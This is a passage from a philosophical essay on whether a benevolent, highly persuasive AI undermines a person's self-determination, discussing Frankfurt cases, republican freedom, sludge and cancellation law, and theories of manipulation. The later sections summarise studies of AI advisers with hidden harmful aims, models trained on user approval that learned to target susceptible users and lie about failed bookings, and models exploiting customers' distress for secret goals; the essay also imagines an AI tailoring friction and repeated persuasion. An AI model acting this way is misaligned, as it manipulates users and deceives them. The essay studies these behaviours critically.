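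Nothing like this happened to Ana. She met the colleague, tried the work and found that she liked it. Some new parents and religious converts say they changed just as much, without foreseeing or controlling the change, and we still regard their later actions as their own. By these compatibilists' standard, Ana's resignation is her own.

### Whether a planner is worse than chance

Another compatibilist reply is that a planner's influence undermines responsibility no more than chance would if it had the same effect. De Marco and Cyr describe Natalie, who is as sweet as Sally until an electromagnetic storm gives her the same murderous values that manipulators gave Sally. If Natalie isn't responsible, manipulation can't be the reason. John Martin Fischer, in *Zygote Argument Remixed*, replaces the goddess who creates Ernie with an ordinary couple, John and Mary. Fischer thinks that even if they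 conceived Ernie so that he would do a specific thing thirty years later, their plan is irrelevant to whether he is responsible for doing it.

Michael McKenna runs Pereboom's four-case argument backwards, beginning with the ordinary Plum. He argues that an open-minded person would start by leaving open whether this Plum is responsible. If the four cases don't differ in any way that matters, that person should also leave it open when the neuroscientists press the button. Cova, in *It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, concludes that ordinary people's intuitions about zygote cases don't support the zygote argument against compatibilism.

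These are good replies about responsibility, but Ana's question is about self-determination. Fischer himself has suggested that we are troubled by manipulated people's loss of autonomy, which he thinks responsibility doesn't require. Ana could be fully responsible for resigning, and have nobody else to blame if she regrets it, without having been in charge of where her life was going.

A planner also differs from chance because it may try again if the person does something else. Had Ana met her old colleague by accident, the meeting might have affected her in the same way. But if she had shrugged it off, her reaction would not have led to another meeting, whereas a planner might have sent a second colleague because the first had failed.

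Todd suggests a way to detect such control. In his version of the story, Diana wants Ernie to tell a lie but says she has left it up to him. Ernie is torn, and both choices fit his character, yet Diana is completely relaxed as the moment approaches. Todd argues that if the choice were really up to Ernie, she would have to worry that he might tell the truth, so her calm is evidence that it isn't. Her calm is only evidence, since Ernie would be no freer if she forgot what she had arranged and began to worry. Todd makes an exception for someone who can literally see the future, and sets aside cases where a person's settled character makes the choice predictable.

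Some critics of Molina similarly argue that God must take risks if people are to be free. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the usual answer, that this argument assumes the incompatibility it is supposed to prove.

Todd's test is still useful for a digital mind, which can only estimate the probabilities of future events. If there is a 60 percent chance that Ana will agree tonight to resign, a mind that badly wants her to leave should be nervous about her answer. If it is relaxed about whether she will leave by the end of the year, it probably intends to keep trying.

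### An intervener who never has to act

Frankfurt described a planner of this kind in a 1969 paper, *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. Black wants Jones to do something but would rather not interfere, so he watches Jones make up his mind. If Jones were about to decide against it, Black would step in and make him decide in favour. Jones decides in favour for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Frankfurt concludes that Jones is responsible for what he does even though he couldn't have done anything else.

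Critics ask how Black can know what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, Frankfurt has assumed that Jones's choice is determined, which his opponents think would already make Jones unfree. If the sign doesn't guarantee the decision, Jones might still decide the other way before Black can act. Todd notes that philosophers have not settled this dispute.

Even if Frankfurt is right about this one decision, he hasn't shown that Jones runs his own life. Suppose that for ten years Black was ready to intervene in every important decision Jones made, but never had to because Jones always chose what Black wanted. Each decision would be Jones's own. But his judgement would have made no difference if he had ever disagreed with Black, so he would have lived as he thought best only because Black agreed with him.

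### Power that someone holds but doesn't use

Philosophers in the old republican tradition of political thought say that Jones is unfree for as long as Black has this power. On Philip Pettit's account, one person dominates another in a choice to the extent that the first can interfere in it, whether or not they ever do, and the second doesn't control that power. The tradition's usual example is a slave whose kind master lets him do whatever he likes. The slave is unfree because this depends on the master staying kind.

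Interference that a person controls doesn't make them unfree. In *The Power to Nudge*, Schmidt (2017) retells Pettit's example of someone who wants to eat less sugar. They give their partner the key to the candy cabinet but can get it back on 24 hours' notice. The partner keeps the cabinet locked without imposing their own will.

Schmidt uses this account to ask whether people who are nudged control those who nudge them. A rider who lets a horse go where it likes still controls it if she could turn it whenever she wanted, so control doesn't require constant supervision. But it does require more than consent, because someone can agree to an arrangement and then have no way to end it.

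Schmidt thinks people can control a government that nudges them. This requires that a watchful person can spot each nudge and understand its purpose with reasonable effort, and that citizens can contest the policy through elections, courts and campaign groups. He argues that nudges often meet the first requirement more easily than drug regulation or farm subsidies. He even thinks worries about domination favour more public nudging, because it can limit what companies do. Companies also nudge people, usually without explaining why or answering to voters, and a government can respond with measures such as traffic-light nutrition labels on their food.

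Schmidt's requirements are much harder to meet when the nudger is a superior persuader. A watchful employee can notice a pension default, but Ana could hardly work out that the mind had arranged a meeting that looked accidental. An honest mind would tell her if she asked, but knowing might not be enough. The rider controls the horse because the horse cannot change where she wants to go. If it could, she might never pull the reins. Ana may have the right to dismiss the mind, but she will use that right only if she thinks she should, and the mind influences what she thinks. Voters would have the same difficulty if the minds they were supposed to control also advised them on how to vote.

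This view seems to imply that Ana's friends also make her unfree, since they too can influence her in ways that she doesn't control. But their influence is usually modest, she can influence them in return, and other friends will tell her something different. She has none of these protections against a superior persuader that she consults about everything. A harder problem for republicans is that such a mind cannot easily get rid of its ability to persuade. If just having that ability makes Ana unfree, then she is unfree however the mind behaves, unless someone else can restrain it.

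### If Ana had said no

Suppose Ana agrees to resign the first time the mind raises the subject over dinner. If she had refused, an *accepting* mind would have dropped the matter and helped her plan the next diving season, while a *persistent* mind would have come back with a better approach in November, and again in the spring, until she agreed. Because she agreed at once, both minds would have said and done the same things.

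Flint could say that she was free in both cases, because she could have refused every time. Compatibilists who look only at her reasons, or at how she acquired them, must also treat the two cases alike, since her reasons and their history are the same in both. Frankfurt would compare the persistent mind to Black and say that she is responsible for resigning, since the mind never had to try again.

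Todd's test distinguishes the two minds. The accepting mind has reason to be nervous at dinner because a refusal would end its plan, while the persistent mind can relax because a refusal would only delay its plan.

Republicans would say that Ana is unfree in both cases unless she can stop the mind against its will. They would compare the accepting mind to the kind master, who could change his mind tomorrow. They are right that its good character gives her no guarantee, but they understate how much the two minds differ in the meantime. Her refusal settles whether she goes on diving if the mind is accepting, whereas with the persistent mind her judgement counts only when it agrees with the plan, as Jones's did with Black. Standing ready to intervene is therefore a more direct threat to self-determination than arranging circumstances, as long as the arrangement leaves her a real chance to refuse.

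A mind that never mentioned resigning again, but filled Ana's calendar with rescue work to wear her down, would not have accepted her refusal. But it could reasonably raise the subject again if a doctor found something wrong with her lungs. A useful test is whether it would have returned to the subject if she had already said yes. It would still have told her about her lungs, but it would have had no reason to try a more persuasive argument.

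Ana can't easily tell which kind of mind she is dealing with, because she can't learn how it treats refusals from a long record of agreeing with it. She would learn more from the times when she refused something else it wanted and then watched whether it raised the subject again in another form.

The difference between the two minds also depends on how persuasive they are. Suppose each attempt has a 60 percent chance of success, regardless of earlier attempts. Out of 100 divers, the accepting mind gets 60 to resign, while a persistent mind that tries up to three times gets about 94. At 95 percent, the accepting mind gets 95 and the persistent one nearly all 100. Treating the attempts as independent again exaggerates the effect of persistence, but at 95 percent persistence can add at most five resignations. A mind that accurate could sincerely promise to accept every refusal, and it would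 rarely be refused. It would be almost in the position of Molina's God, who never has to ask twice because he chose the right circumstances the first time.

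## Delay, effort and other friction on options that stay open

A digital mind that had given up on changing Ana's view of diving could leave her free to dive but make diving more of a nuisance. Every season she has to renew her medical certificate and sign a new contract, and the mind usually handles her paperwork. It could leave both forms for her to fill in, or book the medical for an awkward hour.

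Friction is the time, effort, confusion or embarrassment attached to an option. People often call harmful friction "sludge", though they disagree about what makes it harmful. Thaler, in *Nudge, not sludge* (2018), applies the word to "nudging for evil", and in Quartz's *Sludge takes nudge theory to new manipulative levels* he defines sludge by two characteristics, "Friction and bad intentions". By that test a benevolent mind could never produce sludge, however many forms it made people fill in. Sunstein, in *Sludge Audits*, defines sludge as excessive or unjustified friction, including friction that people find frustrating, stigmatizing or humiliating. His definition is more useful here because it applies to a well-meaning mind as much as to a greedy company.

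### Ordeals and cooling-off periods

Some friction is justified. The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser (1982), in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, argued that a government should sometimes make benefits tedious to claim. If officials can't tell who needs help, they can make everyone queue for it, and people who don't need it much will stay at home. The queue wastes the time of those who come, but more of the money reaches them.

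Sunstein (2018), in *Sludge and Ordeals*, accepts that friction can ration benefits in this way, but thinks this and similar defences are usually much more attractive in principle than in practice. The United States government imposed 9.78 billion hours of paperwork on Americans in 2015. Paperwork stops people who don't need a benefit, but also people who need it badly and keep putting off the form. Someone who is ill or has two jobs may need the money most and have the least time to queue.

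Friction can also protect people from hasty choices. If Ana's contract delayed every resignation by two weeks and let her withdraw it in the meantime, she would have time to reconsider after someone talked her into resigning at dinner. With a cooling-off period like this, someone who still wants to leave only has to wait. Sludge requires continued effort, so it can stop people from doing something they wanted to do all along.

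### A simple model of effort

In the simplest model of friction, a person leaves an arrangement if leaving is worth more to them than the effort it takes. Suppose a company automatically enrols three divers in a retraining scheme, and all three want to leave. Ben would spend up to 5 minutes to leave, Carla up to 20 and Dina up to 60. The digital mind that runs the scheme knows these limits and can set a different exit procedure for each diver.

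| | Would spend | Procedure without a cap | Procedure with a 10-minute cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 5 minutes | 6 minutes, stays | 6 minutes, stays |
| Carla | 20 minutes | 21 minutes, stays | 10 minutes, leaves |
| Dina | 60 minutes | 61 minutes, stays | 10 minutes, leaves |

Without a cap, the mind can keep all three people, though each is free to leave, but only if it predicts each of them accurately. If it had to use one procedure for everybody, it could keep Dina only by making them all spend more than an hour, and people would complain. Tailored friction also can't screen people by how much they value leaving, as an ordeal is meant to, because it stops Dina as surely as Ben even though leaving is worth twelve times as much to her.

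With a cap of 10 minutes, the mind can stop only Ben from leaving. The cap therefore protects the people who most want to leave, which is a strong argument for it.

The model underestimates how much friction harms people who procrastinate. Suppose Elena loses the equivalent of one minute for every day she stays in the scheme, the procedure for leaving takes 10 minutes, and she gives future effort half the weight of effort today. She would lose 10 minutes by leaving now. If she leaves tomorrow, the loss seems to be only 6 minutes, with 1 for the extra day and 5 for the discounted effort. So she waits, and the next day she reasons the same way. After a year she has lost the equivalent of 365 minutes by putting off a 10-minute procedure. She would leave at once only if the procedure took less than 2 minutes, so a 10-minute cap is far too high for people like her.

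The effect of friction depends on the difference between options, so making one easier affects a choice in the same way as making the other harder. Suppose Ana's diving paperwork and the application for the rescue job take 40 minutes each. If the mind fills in the rescue application for her, diving takes 40 minutes more than the rescue job. The difference would be the same if the mind had instead doubled the diving paperwork. Ana is better off with the help, but it pushes her toward the rescue job just as hard. A cap on friction wouldn't prevent this, because the diving forms take as long as before. A better rule than forbidding help is that if the mind offers to fill in one set of forms, it must offer to fill in the other.

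### Dark patterns and censorship

Dark patterns are interface designs that push people into choices they wouldn't otherwise make, often by making refusal tedious. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz (2021) tested them on a large, nationally representative sample of American adults. They told participants they now had an identity-theft protection plan, free at first and then with a monthly fee. One group could simply accept or decline. A second group faced mild dark patterns. They saw acceptance marked as recommended, and to decline they had to choose words that made refusal sound careless and then give a reason. A third group faced aggressive dark patterns, which added several pages about identity theft, with a timer that stopped participants from skipping ahead, and a confusing final question.

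Only 11 percent of the first group accepted the plan, compared with 26 percent of those who faced mild dark patterns and 42 percent of those who faced aggressive ones. The designs mixed effort with shame and confusion, so effort alone doesn't explain the 31-point difference. But when Luguri and Strahilevitz tested designs separately in a second experiment, obstruction, hidden information and trick questions were among the more effective. The aggressive version also made people angry, while the mild version didn't clearly do so. A mind that has to keep Ana's goodwill would presumably choose the mild version.

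Strahilevitz later worked on dark patterns with Matthew Kugler and Marshini Chetty. *Designed to Deceive*, a University of Chicago article about their research, warns that knowledge isn't enough to beat such designs. This is hardly surprising with friction, since knowing why a form is long doesn't make it quicker to fill in.

Governments use friction too. The political scientist Margaret Roberts (2018) argues in *Censored* that the Chinese government controls what most people read largely by making some material inconvenient to reach. People can get to a blocked website through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes their traffic through another country, but finding and running one takes time and often money, and most people don't bother. The blogger Scott Alexander made a similar point in *Beware Trivial Inconveniences* (2009), after getting round the blocks in a Chinese internet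 café with a free online tool. The blocks discouraged people who were only mildly curious, though they couldn't stop anyone determined.

Friction can also backfire. In 2014, during protests in Hong Kong, the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram. Roberts and William Hobbs found that roughly half of Instagram's users in mainland China stopped using it, but that the block led millions of people to get VPNs. The VPNs also gave them access to Twitter, Facebook and long-blocked political pages on Wikipedia, and many who had shown no interest in politics began to read about it.

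People seem to resist friction when it suddenly cuts them off from something they use every day, but tolerate it when it has always been there. Ana would fill in forms for a week to keep her job on the boats, so awkward paperwork won't make her quit. But if she briefly considered training as a deep-water diver, which would tie her to the work for another ten years, a slightly tedious application might be enough to put her off.

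### Cancelling Amazon Prime

In the best-known case of commercial friction, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, sued Amazon over its paid membership, Prime. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleged that the main purpose of Prime's cancellation process had been to thwart people who tried to cancel. Amazon named the process "Iliad", which the FTC took as a reference to Homer's epic about the long Trojan War. Joining took one or two clicks, while cancelling took six clicks through four pages with 15 options. Courthouse News reports that several of these pages invited customers to stay, for example by offering a discount.

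Prime cancellations fell by 14 percent after Amazon introduced its Iliad cancellation process, according to internal documents described in Vice's *FTC Sues Amazon Over Tricking Users Into Signing Up for Prime*. If Iliad caused the whole drop, about six in seven of the people who would otherwise have cancelled still did so. The effort model predicts this result when everyone faces the same process and it takes minutes rather than hours. A process tailored to each subscriber could have kept many more of them from cancelling.

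Amazon and the FTC settled in September 2025, on the fourth day of a jury trial (Goodwin, *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships*, 2025). Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and $1.5 billion in refunds. The FTC estimates that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation affected 35 million people. The settlement requires Amazon to let customers cancel by the same method they used to sign up, through a process that is not "difficult, costly, confusing or time consuming" (quoted in Fox 13 News, *Amazon to pay $2.5B for tricking customers into Prime memberships, FTC alleges*). An Amazon spokesman maintains that the company has always followed the law (PBS, *Amazon to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC allegations*).

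The case settled, so the jury never decided how much friction is too much. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires companies to provide "simple mechanisms" for stopping recurring charges. According to Courthouse News, the judge found shortly before the trial that there was competing evidence on what "simple" means and on whether Iliad was simple.

### Where the law stands

In October 2024 the FTC adopted a general "click to cancel" rule, which required a simple way to cancel any subscription, whether people had bought it online, by phone or in person. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in July 2025, days before companies had to comply with all of it. The court found that the FTC had skipped a preliminary analysis that the law requires.

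The FTC started again in March 2026 by asking for public comments in a notice, *Rule Concerning the Use of Prenotification Negative Option Plans* (2026). The notice reports that complaints about such subscriptions rose from at least 33 a day in late 2020 to more than 90 a day in 2025. The agency has also kept suing companies under older laws. The *Wiley Consumer Protection Download* of October 13, 2026 describes a case that the FTC and two states had just brought against a contact lens retailer, partly for allegedly failing to explain properly how to cancel automatic refills.

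New York City has gone further with a rule that Campbell (2026), in *Mamdani announces new Click-to-Cancel rule for New York City*, describes as a revival of the FTC's abandoned one. Since October 1, 2026, the rule has required companies there to make subscriptions as easy to cancel as to start (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

From June 2026, a 2023 EU directive requires online sellers to provide a clearly labelled button for withdrawing from a contract during the cooling-off period, which is usually 14 days. The EU's Digital Services Act restricts manipulative design on online platforms more generally, and lists making a service harder to leave than to join as a practice of concern.

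### Caps, equal effort and audits

A cap on friction is easy to state and doesn't require anyone to prove bad intentions, but a limit in minutes doesn't restrict what a persuader can say in that time. In its notice, the FTC asks whether it is unfair to answer a request to cancel with a "Save", its term for a discount or other incentive to stay. A Save from an ordinary company is an irritation, but a superior persuader could keep Dina with ten minutes of friendly conversation, even though ten minutes of forms would not have stopped her. AI systems have already changed many people's minds in conversations of about that length. A cap for such persuaders would have to limit what happens while someone is leaving as well as how long it takes, perhaps by forbidding any argument the person hasn't asked for.

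The cap would have to cover the total delay across tasks, because a mind that handles much of someone's life could otherwise add nine minutes to each of fifty tasks without exceeding the cap on any of them.

The principle behind New York's rule, that leaving should take no more effort than joining, doesn't require a numerical limit on effort. A company that wants people to join with one click has to let them leave with one click, and if it makes joining harder in response, people at least get longer to think before they commit. The principle works badly for defaults, however. Staff who are automatically enrolled in a pension plan make no effort to join, and leaving always takes some effort, so a strict version of the rule would forbid automatic enrolment.

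Leaving can also become harder over time without anyone adding a step. Ana may have started using the digital mind with one click, but by now she would have to teach a replacement everything the current one has learned about her. A right to take her records to another adviser would help more than a one-click cancel button, which would not reduce that work.

Sunstein's sludge audits are more flexible. He wants companies and public institutions to regularly catalogue the friction they impose and how it burdens people. Auditors can find obstacles that no legislator thought of and weigh them against whatever good they do. How well an audit works depends on what the auditors count. If Carla closes the page when she sees that leaving takes 21 minutes, she never appears in a record of how long people took to leave. If the mind tailors its friction to all three divers, none of them leaves and that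 record is empty.

The FTC asks in its notice how often people try to cancel and fail, and how long cancelling takes at the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles as well as on average. The tailored procedures for Ben, Carla and Dina average 29 minutes, but that figure describes none of them well. Auditors who pose as customers would have a similar problem. They would see only the friction the system picked for them, so they would need its records for everyone.

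### Friction that no clock records

In the Civil Service College's *Nudge and Sludge*, the behavioural scientist Dilip Soman points out that people about to receive a subsidy may feel guilt, embarrassment, shame or loss of face. Officials who have never been in that position can't anticipate these feelings, which may keep people away even when the process is efficient.

Companies sometimes create such feelings deliberately. Amazon customers who didn't want Prime had to press a button that read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", which made declining look foolish. Amazon's settlement with the FTC forbids it to use that button. The FTC could object to the button because anyone could read its wording.

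The exchange between Ana and the digital mind would be much harder to regulate. When it offers to enrol her in the rescue course, she can say "no thanks" in two seconds, but she may still find this hard because the mind has been kind to her for years and she doesn't like to disappoint it. A friction cap permits two seconds, and "yes please" takes just as long, so the exchange also meets the equal-effort standard. The mind may have done nothing to cause the difficulty. If it is sincerely worried about her, letting her see that makes refusing harder, but hiding it would be less than honest.

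Auditors could try to measure this by letting a random half of the divers send their refusals through a neutral office. If many more people refuse in that half than in the other, embarrassment was keeping people from refusing. But the test would probably understate the problem, because Ana would know that the mind would still hear about her refusal and that she would be talking to it again at breakfast.

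## When steering for someone's good becomes manipulation

When Ana agrees to take the rescue course because she hates to disappoint the digital mind, some philosophers would say it has manipulated her, and others would not. They agree about clear cases, such as a husband who makes his wife doubt her memory so that she will rely on his. But they disagree about what makes those cases wrong, and therefore about what a kind and truthful persuader has to avoid.

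### What a manipulator does wrong

Sunstein counts an influence as manipulative to the extent that it doesn't sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflection. A subliminal message is clearly manipulative by this standard. A photograph of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet is harder to judge, because it appeals to disgust more than to thought, yet many people wouldn't call it manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sunstein doubts that anyone can define the everyday concept of manipulation precisely, but thinks an approximate definition is good enough for a legal right against some forms of it.

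Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. It typically exploits weaknesses in how they make decisions. Fritzen (2023), in *AI-Nudging and Individual Autonomy*, repeats their example of a nutrition label, which steers shoppers away from unhealthy food but doesn't manipulate them, because they can see it and tell what it is for. The definition doesn't easily fit guilt trips and nagging, which are rarely hidden. For example, a parent whose teenager keeps nagging for a new phone knows what the teenager is doing.

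Robert Noggle starts from standards for states of mind. A belief should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and an emotion should fit the situation. A manipulator tries to make someone fall short of these standards, as Iago does when he makes Othello suspect his faithful wife. Noggle's 2025 version also covers nagging, which he thinks works by getting people to act against their better judgement. But nagging doesn't always work this way, since a parent nagged for a phone may reasonably decide that peace and quiet is worth the price.

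Michael Klenk looks at the influencer instead. On his account, manipulators don't care whether their method shows people good reasons for doing what the manipulator wants. The philosopher Claudia Mills similarly writes that a manipulator treats reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do if it works. Two people could therefore say the same words to Ana, and only one would be manipulating her. Marcia Baron treats manipulativeness as the vice of trying too hard to influence other people, or of doing so in the wrong ways or for the wrong ends.

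Ana's reluctance to disappoint the mind resembles a medical case that Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug, and the unconvinced patient takes it to stay on good terms with him. The three writers count this as manipulation by pressure. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would find nothing hidden in it. The digital mind may differ from the doctor, because it may sincerely worry about Ana without using her fear of disappointing it to get its way. But if it notices that her reason for agreeing has nothing to do with the course and enrols her anyway, Klenk would have grounds to object.

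### Why meaning well is not an excuse

Hardly any philosophers think that manipulation is wrong only when it harms people. That view would imply that manipulating people for their own good is never wrong. Suppose Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner and is tempted to go back, and her friend Irving uses a manipulative trick to stop her. Most people would forgive him. But it would have been better to stop her by talking to her honestly, which suggests that the manipulation counted against what he did even though it helped her.

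*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) draws the same distinction for AI, separating the harm of undermining someone's reasoning from the harm of any bad decision that results. Massimo Renzo explains why the first harm remains when the manipulator is kind. Someone who manipulates you into reaching your own goal has made your happiness their aim, but has not left you free to choose whether and how to pursue it.

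Sarah Buss disagrees, arguing that manipulation usually relies on people making their own choices, so it doesn't take away their autonomy, and that much of it is harmless or even valuable, as in courtship. She is probably right about courtship, but there both people can try to charm and outmanoeuvre each other, which Ana can't do with a superior persuader.

Such a persuader also has less excuse than Irving, who may have had no honest way to keep Tonya from going back. A mind that can use good reasons to talk almost anyone into almost anything hardly ever needs a trick, so the better it is at persuasion, the harder it is to justify its manipulating people.

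### Whether nudges are reasons

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that a well-designed nudge gives people a reason. He therefore disagrees both with critics of nudging, who often say that it bypasses people's reasoning, and with its defenders, who tend to accept this and reply that such influences are unavoidable. For Levy, a reason is a consideration in favour of doing or believing something, and a reasoning mechanism is any part of the mind whose function is to respond to such considerations appropriately. It needn't be slow or conscious. The pension default gave a reason to employees who took it as advice from the company.

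Ballot papers are a harder case for Levy, because a candidate's place on the ballot depends on a draw or the alphabet and is no reason to vote for them. Yet candidates at the top gain a few extra votes, and in Australia, where voting is compulsory, by one estimate 0.7 percent of voters number the candidates from top to bottom. Levy replies that a mechanism whose function is to respond to reasons can still misfire. He concludes that refusing to nudge people may threaten their autonomy by depriving them of good reasons.

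This is a good defence of nudges that point to something relevant, but it doesn't cover all nudges. If a company pays to have its pension fund listed first, employees may use the same mental shortcut and end up worse off. We still have to ask, as Noggle does, whether the nudge leads people into a mistake.

Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, agrees that people can reason well while being nudged. Many of their rules of thumb are good, and they can set a rule aside when they see a better way to decide. But Parmer thinks this creates a different worry about manipulation, because designers can rely on people to guide themselves toward the designers' ends. A superior persuader could do this to someone without finding any flaw in their thinking. The better the person reasons, the more reliably the persuader can predict what they will conclude from a given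 set of reasons.

### An honest persuader who almost always succeeds

Suppose the mind tells Ana at dinner that it wants her to leave diving, and explains why. Everything it says is true, its reasons are good, and it answers her questions fully, including any about reasons to stay. Leaving would make her life better. She resigns, and so do 95 of every 100 divers who have a conversation like this.

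| What makes influence manipulative | Verdict on the dinner | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Too little reflection (Sunstein) | No objection | Giving Ana more reasons than she has time to consider |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | No objection to the aim, perhaps one to the method | Refusing to say how it chose its words and timing |
| Inducing a mistake (Noggle) | No objection | Making a real risk seem larger than it is |
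| Indifference to good reasons (Klenk) | Depends on how the mind chose its reasons | Picking reasons only because they work |
| Influencing too much (Baron) | Perhaps an objection | Going on after Ana has asked it to stop |

Ana knows what the mind wants, but she may not know why it waited until she had a bad week at sea, or why it began with her old colleague's story. Fritzen would probably call this influence hidden, because she thinks people cannot fully understand an AI's influence even when it is easy to notice. That standard is too strict, because nobody fully understands why a friend recommends a particular film either. Alan Strudler more usefully describes manipulation as working only because the person is unaware of how it works. If the mind explained its timing and Ana still found its reasons good, the timing wasn't what persuaded her.

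Klenk's account is the most demanding of these for an honest persuader. Suppose Ana's best reason to leave is the damage to her lungs, but a true remark about her children would move her more. A mind that wanted her to see her reasons clearly would talk mainly about her lungs. A mind that searched thousands of true remarks for the most effective ones would choose the one about her children. If both minds happened to choose the same remarks, Ana couldn't tell them apart.

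According to the encyclopedia, Baron's account alone may not be enough to identify manipulation. Someone who keeps offering sound arguments to a person who has asked them to stop is trying too hard to influence that person, but doesn't seem to be manipulating them. This is right, so a persuader can wrong Ana without manipulating her.

A defender of rational persuasion can reasonably say that a high success rate proves nothing by itself. A doctor who shows patients X-rays of their broken legs persuades nearly all of them to wear a cast, and nobody finds this sinister. But most of those patients would have refused the cast if the X-ray had shown a healthy leg. It matters whether the divers would also have refused to leave if the case for it had been poor.

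Suppose leaving is right for 70 out of 100 divers and wrong for the other 30, and the mind urges all of them to leave, saying only true things. If it persuades 95 percent of the 70 but only 20 percent of the 30, then about 92 percent of those who leave are right to do so, because the divers' own judgement has kept most of the 30 on the boats. If it persuades 95 percent of both groups, only 70 percent of those who leave are right to, the same as the share of all divers who should leave, so being convinced is no evidence that a diver should go.

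A benevolent mind would try to argue only with the 70. If it identified them correctly, everyone who left would be right to leave, even if the divers couldn't tell a strong case from a weak one. But this would depend entirely on the mind's judgement, and if it had put Ana in the wrong group, she would have been just as convinced. The defender should therefore say that the dinner wasn't manipulation, but admit that good reasons protect Ana's self-determination only if she could have recognised bad ones. The persuasion experiments give little reason to think she could, because participants mostly couldn't tell when their partner was making false claims. Ana could test herself by asking the mind to make its best case for staying. If that convinced her just as completely, she would have reason to distrust both convictions.

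### What a hidden aim adds

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied AI advisers that kept their aims secret. They gave 233 people imaginary problems about money, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotions, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. People rated the options, discussed them with an adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

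All the advisers ran on GPT-4o and had the person's personality scores. One kind was neutral. Another had secret instructions to steer people toward a particular harmful option, with points for succeeding. A third had the same instructions and a list of established psychological tactics.

| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, money | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
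| Switched to a harmful option, emotions | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched to the good option, money | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Switched to the good option, emotions | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

Giving the adviser a hidden aim raised harmful switches by about 30 percentage points, and adding the list of tactics did not raise them further. The tactics may even have made the hidden aim easier to notice. In the money problems, 28.9 percent of people whose adviser had the tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2 percent of those whose adviser had only the hidden aim. Still, at least three-quarters of the people in every group found their adviser helpful.

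These people chose between invented options with nothing at stake, so the figures may overstate how easily an adviser could move someone like Ana. The advisers were also trying to do harm, but a well-meaning adviser could hide its aim in the same way, and people would probably be no better at noticing.

Akbulut and colleagues also found that telling a model to use obvious manipulative tactics did not reliably make it more persuasive. In nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, they tested two versions of Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They told one to use tactics such as appeals to fear and guilt. They gave the other only a covert goal and told it not to deceive anyone. In conversations about public policy, 30.3 percent of the first version's replies contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8 percent of the second's, but the first was not significantly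 more persuasive. It did better on some measures in conversations about finance and health.

Shen and colleagues tried four existing methods of detecting manipulation or judging persuasion on the advice conversations they had collected. Only one of the resulting scores, a general rating of persuasiveness, was related to how far people's beliefs had moved, and the correlation was only 0.14. An auditor who finds no guilt trips or false deadlines in Ana's conversations therefore can't conclude that they had little effect on her. Nor would a small effect show that the conversations contained no manipulation, since a guilt trip that fails is still an attempt to manipulate her.

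### Learning to target susceptible people

An AI system can also learn to manipulate people without being told to. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small language model to win approval from simulated users. In one setting, users talked to the model as a therapist about temptations such as drugs, and it learned to encourage them to give in because some approved when it did. Even when only 2 percent of users rewarded this behaviour, the model learned to recognise them from cues about their character, and it gave the others appropriate advice.

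Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed the change. Williams and colleagues also tried removing harmful conversations from the training data, which helped in some settings but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. A model that booked travel stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips.

When the therapy model wrote out its reasoning, it almost always justified its harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Williams and colleagues warn that such reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply. A system's explanation of how much it cares about Ana doesn't show that it is benevolent. Her approval isn't good evidence either, because a system that learns from people's judgements can learn to change them.

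Williams and colleagues got similar harmful behaviour from another model family, Gemma-2, though all their users were simulated. No independent group appears to have replicated the training result. In the closest later work, *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models secret business goals through instructions rather than training. Fourteen pushed the goal, and 12 used customers' distress or money troubles to do it. The exception, GPT-6.1-sol, pushed the goal in at most 2.1 percent of its replies.

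In one of Jiang and colleagues' examples, an airline customer who is very short of money asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no secret goal. When instructed to promote the voucher, it suggested the voucher and presented the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it. Mentioning someone's troubles isn't manipulative in itself, but this customer's troubles were a good reason to take the refund.

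Some philosophers think that manipulation requires an intention, and it isn't obvious that a model like this intends anything. They could say that the model only does something similar to manipulation, or they could blame its designers. Klenk's account avoids this problem because it requires only a lack of concern for whether people see good reasons. Training that rewards approval, however the model gets it, is likely to produce that lack of concern.

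### Whether constant help infantilises people

Fritzen objects to nudging even when a benevolent nudger gives people what they like. In her example, Sandra loves sugar, but her cafeteria keeps nudging her toward fruit until she naturally chooses it. The nudges now match her preferences, but Fritzen thinks they are still wrong and treat her like a child, because her tastes changed through constant exposure rather than her own reflection, and because she now depends on the nudges.

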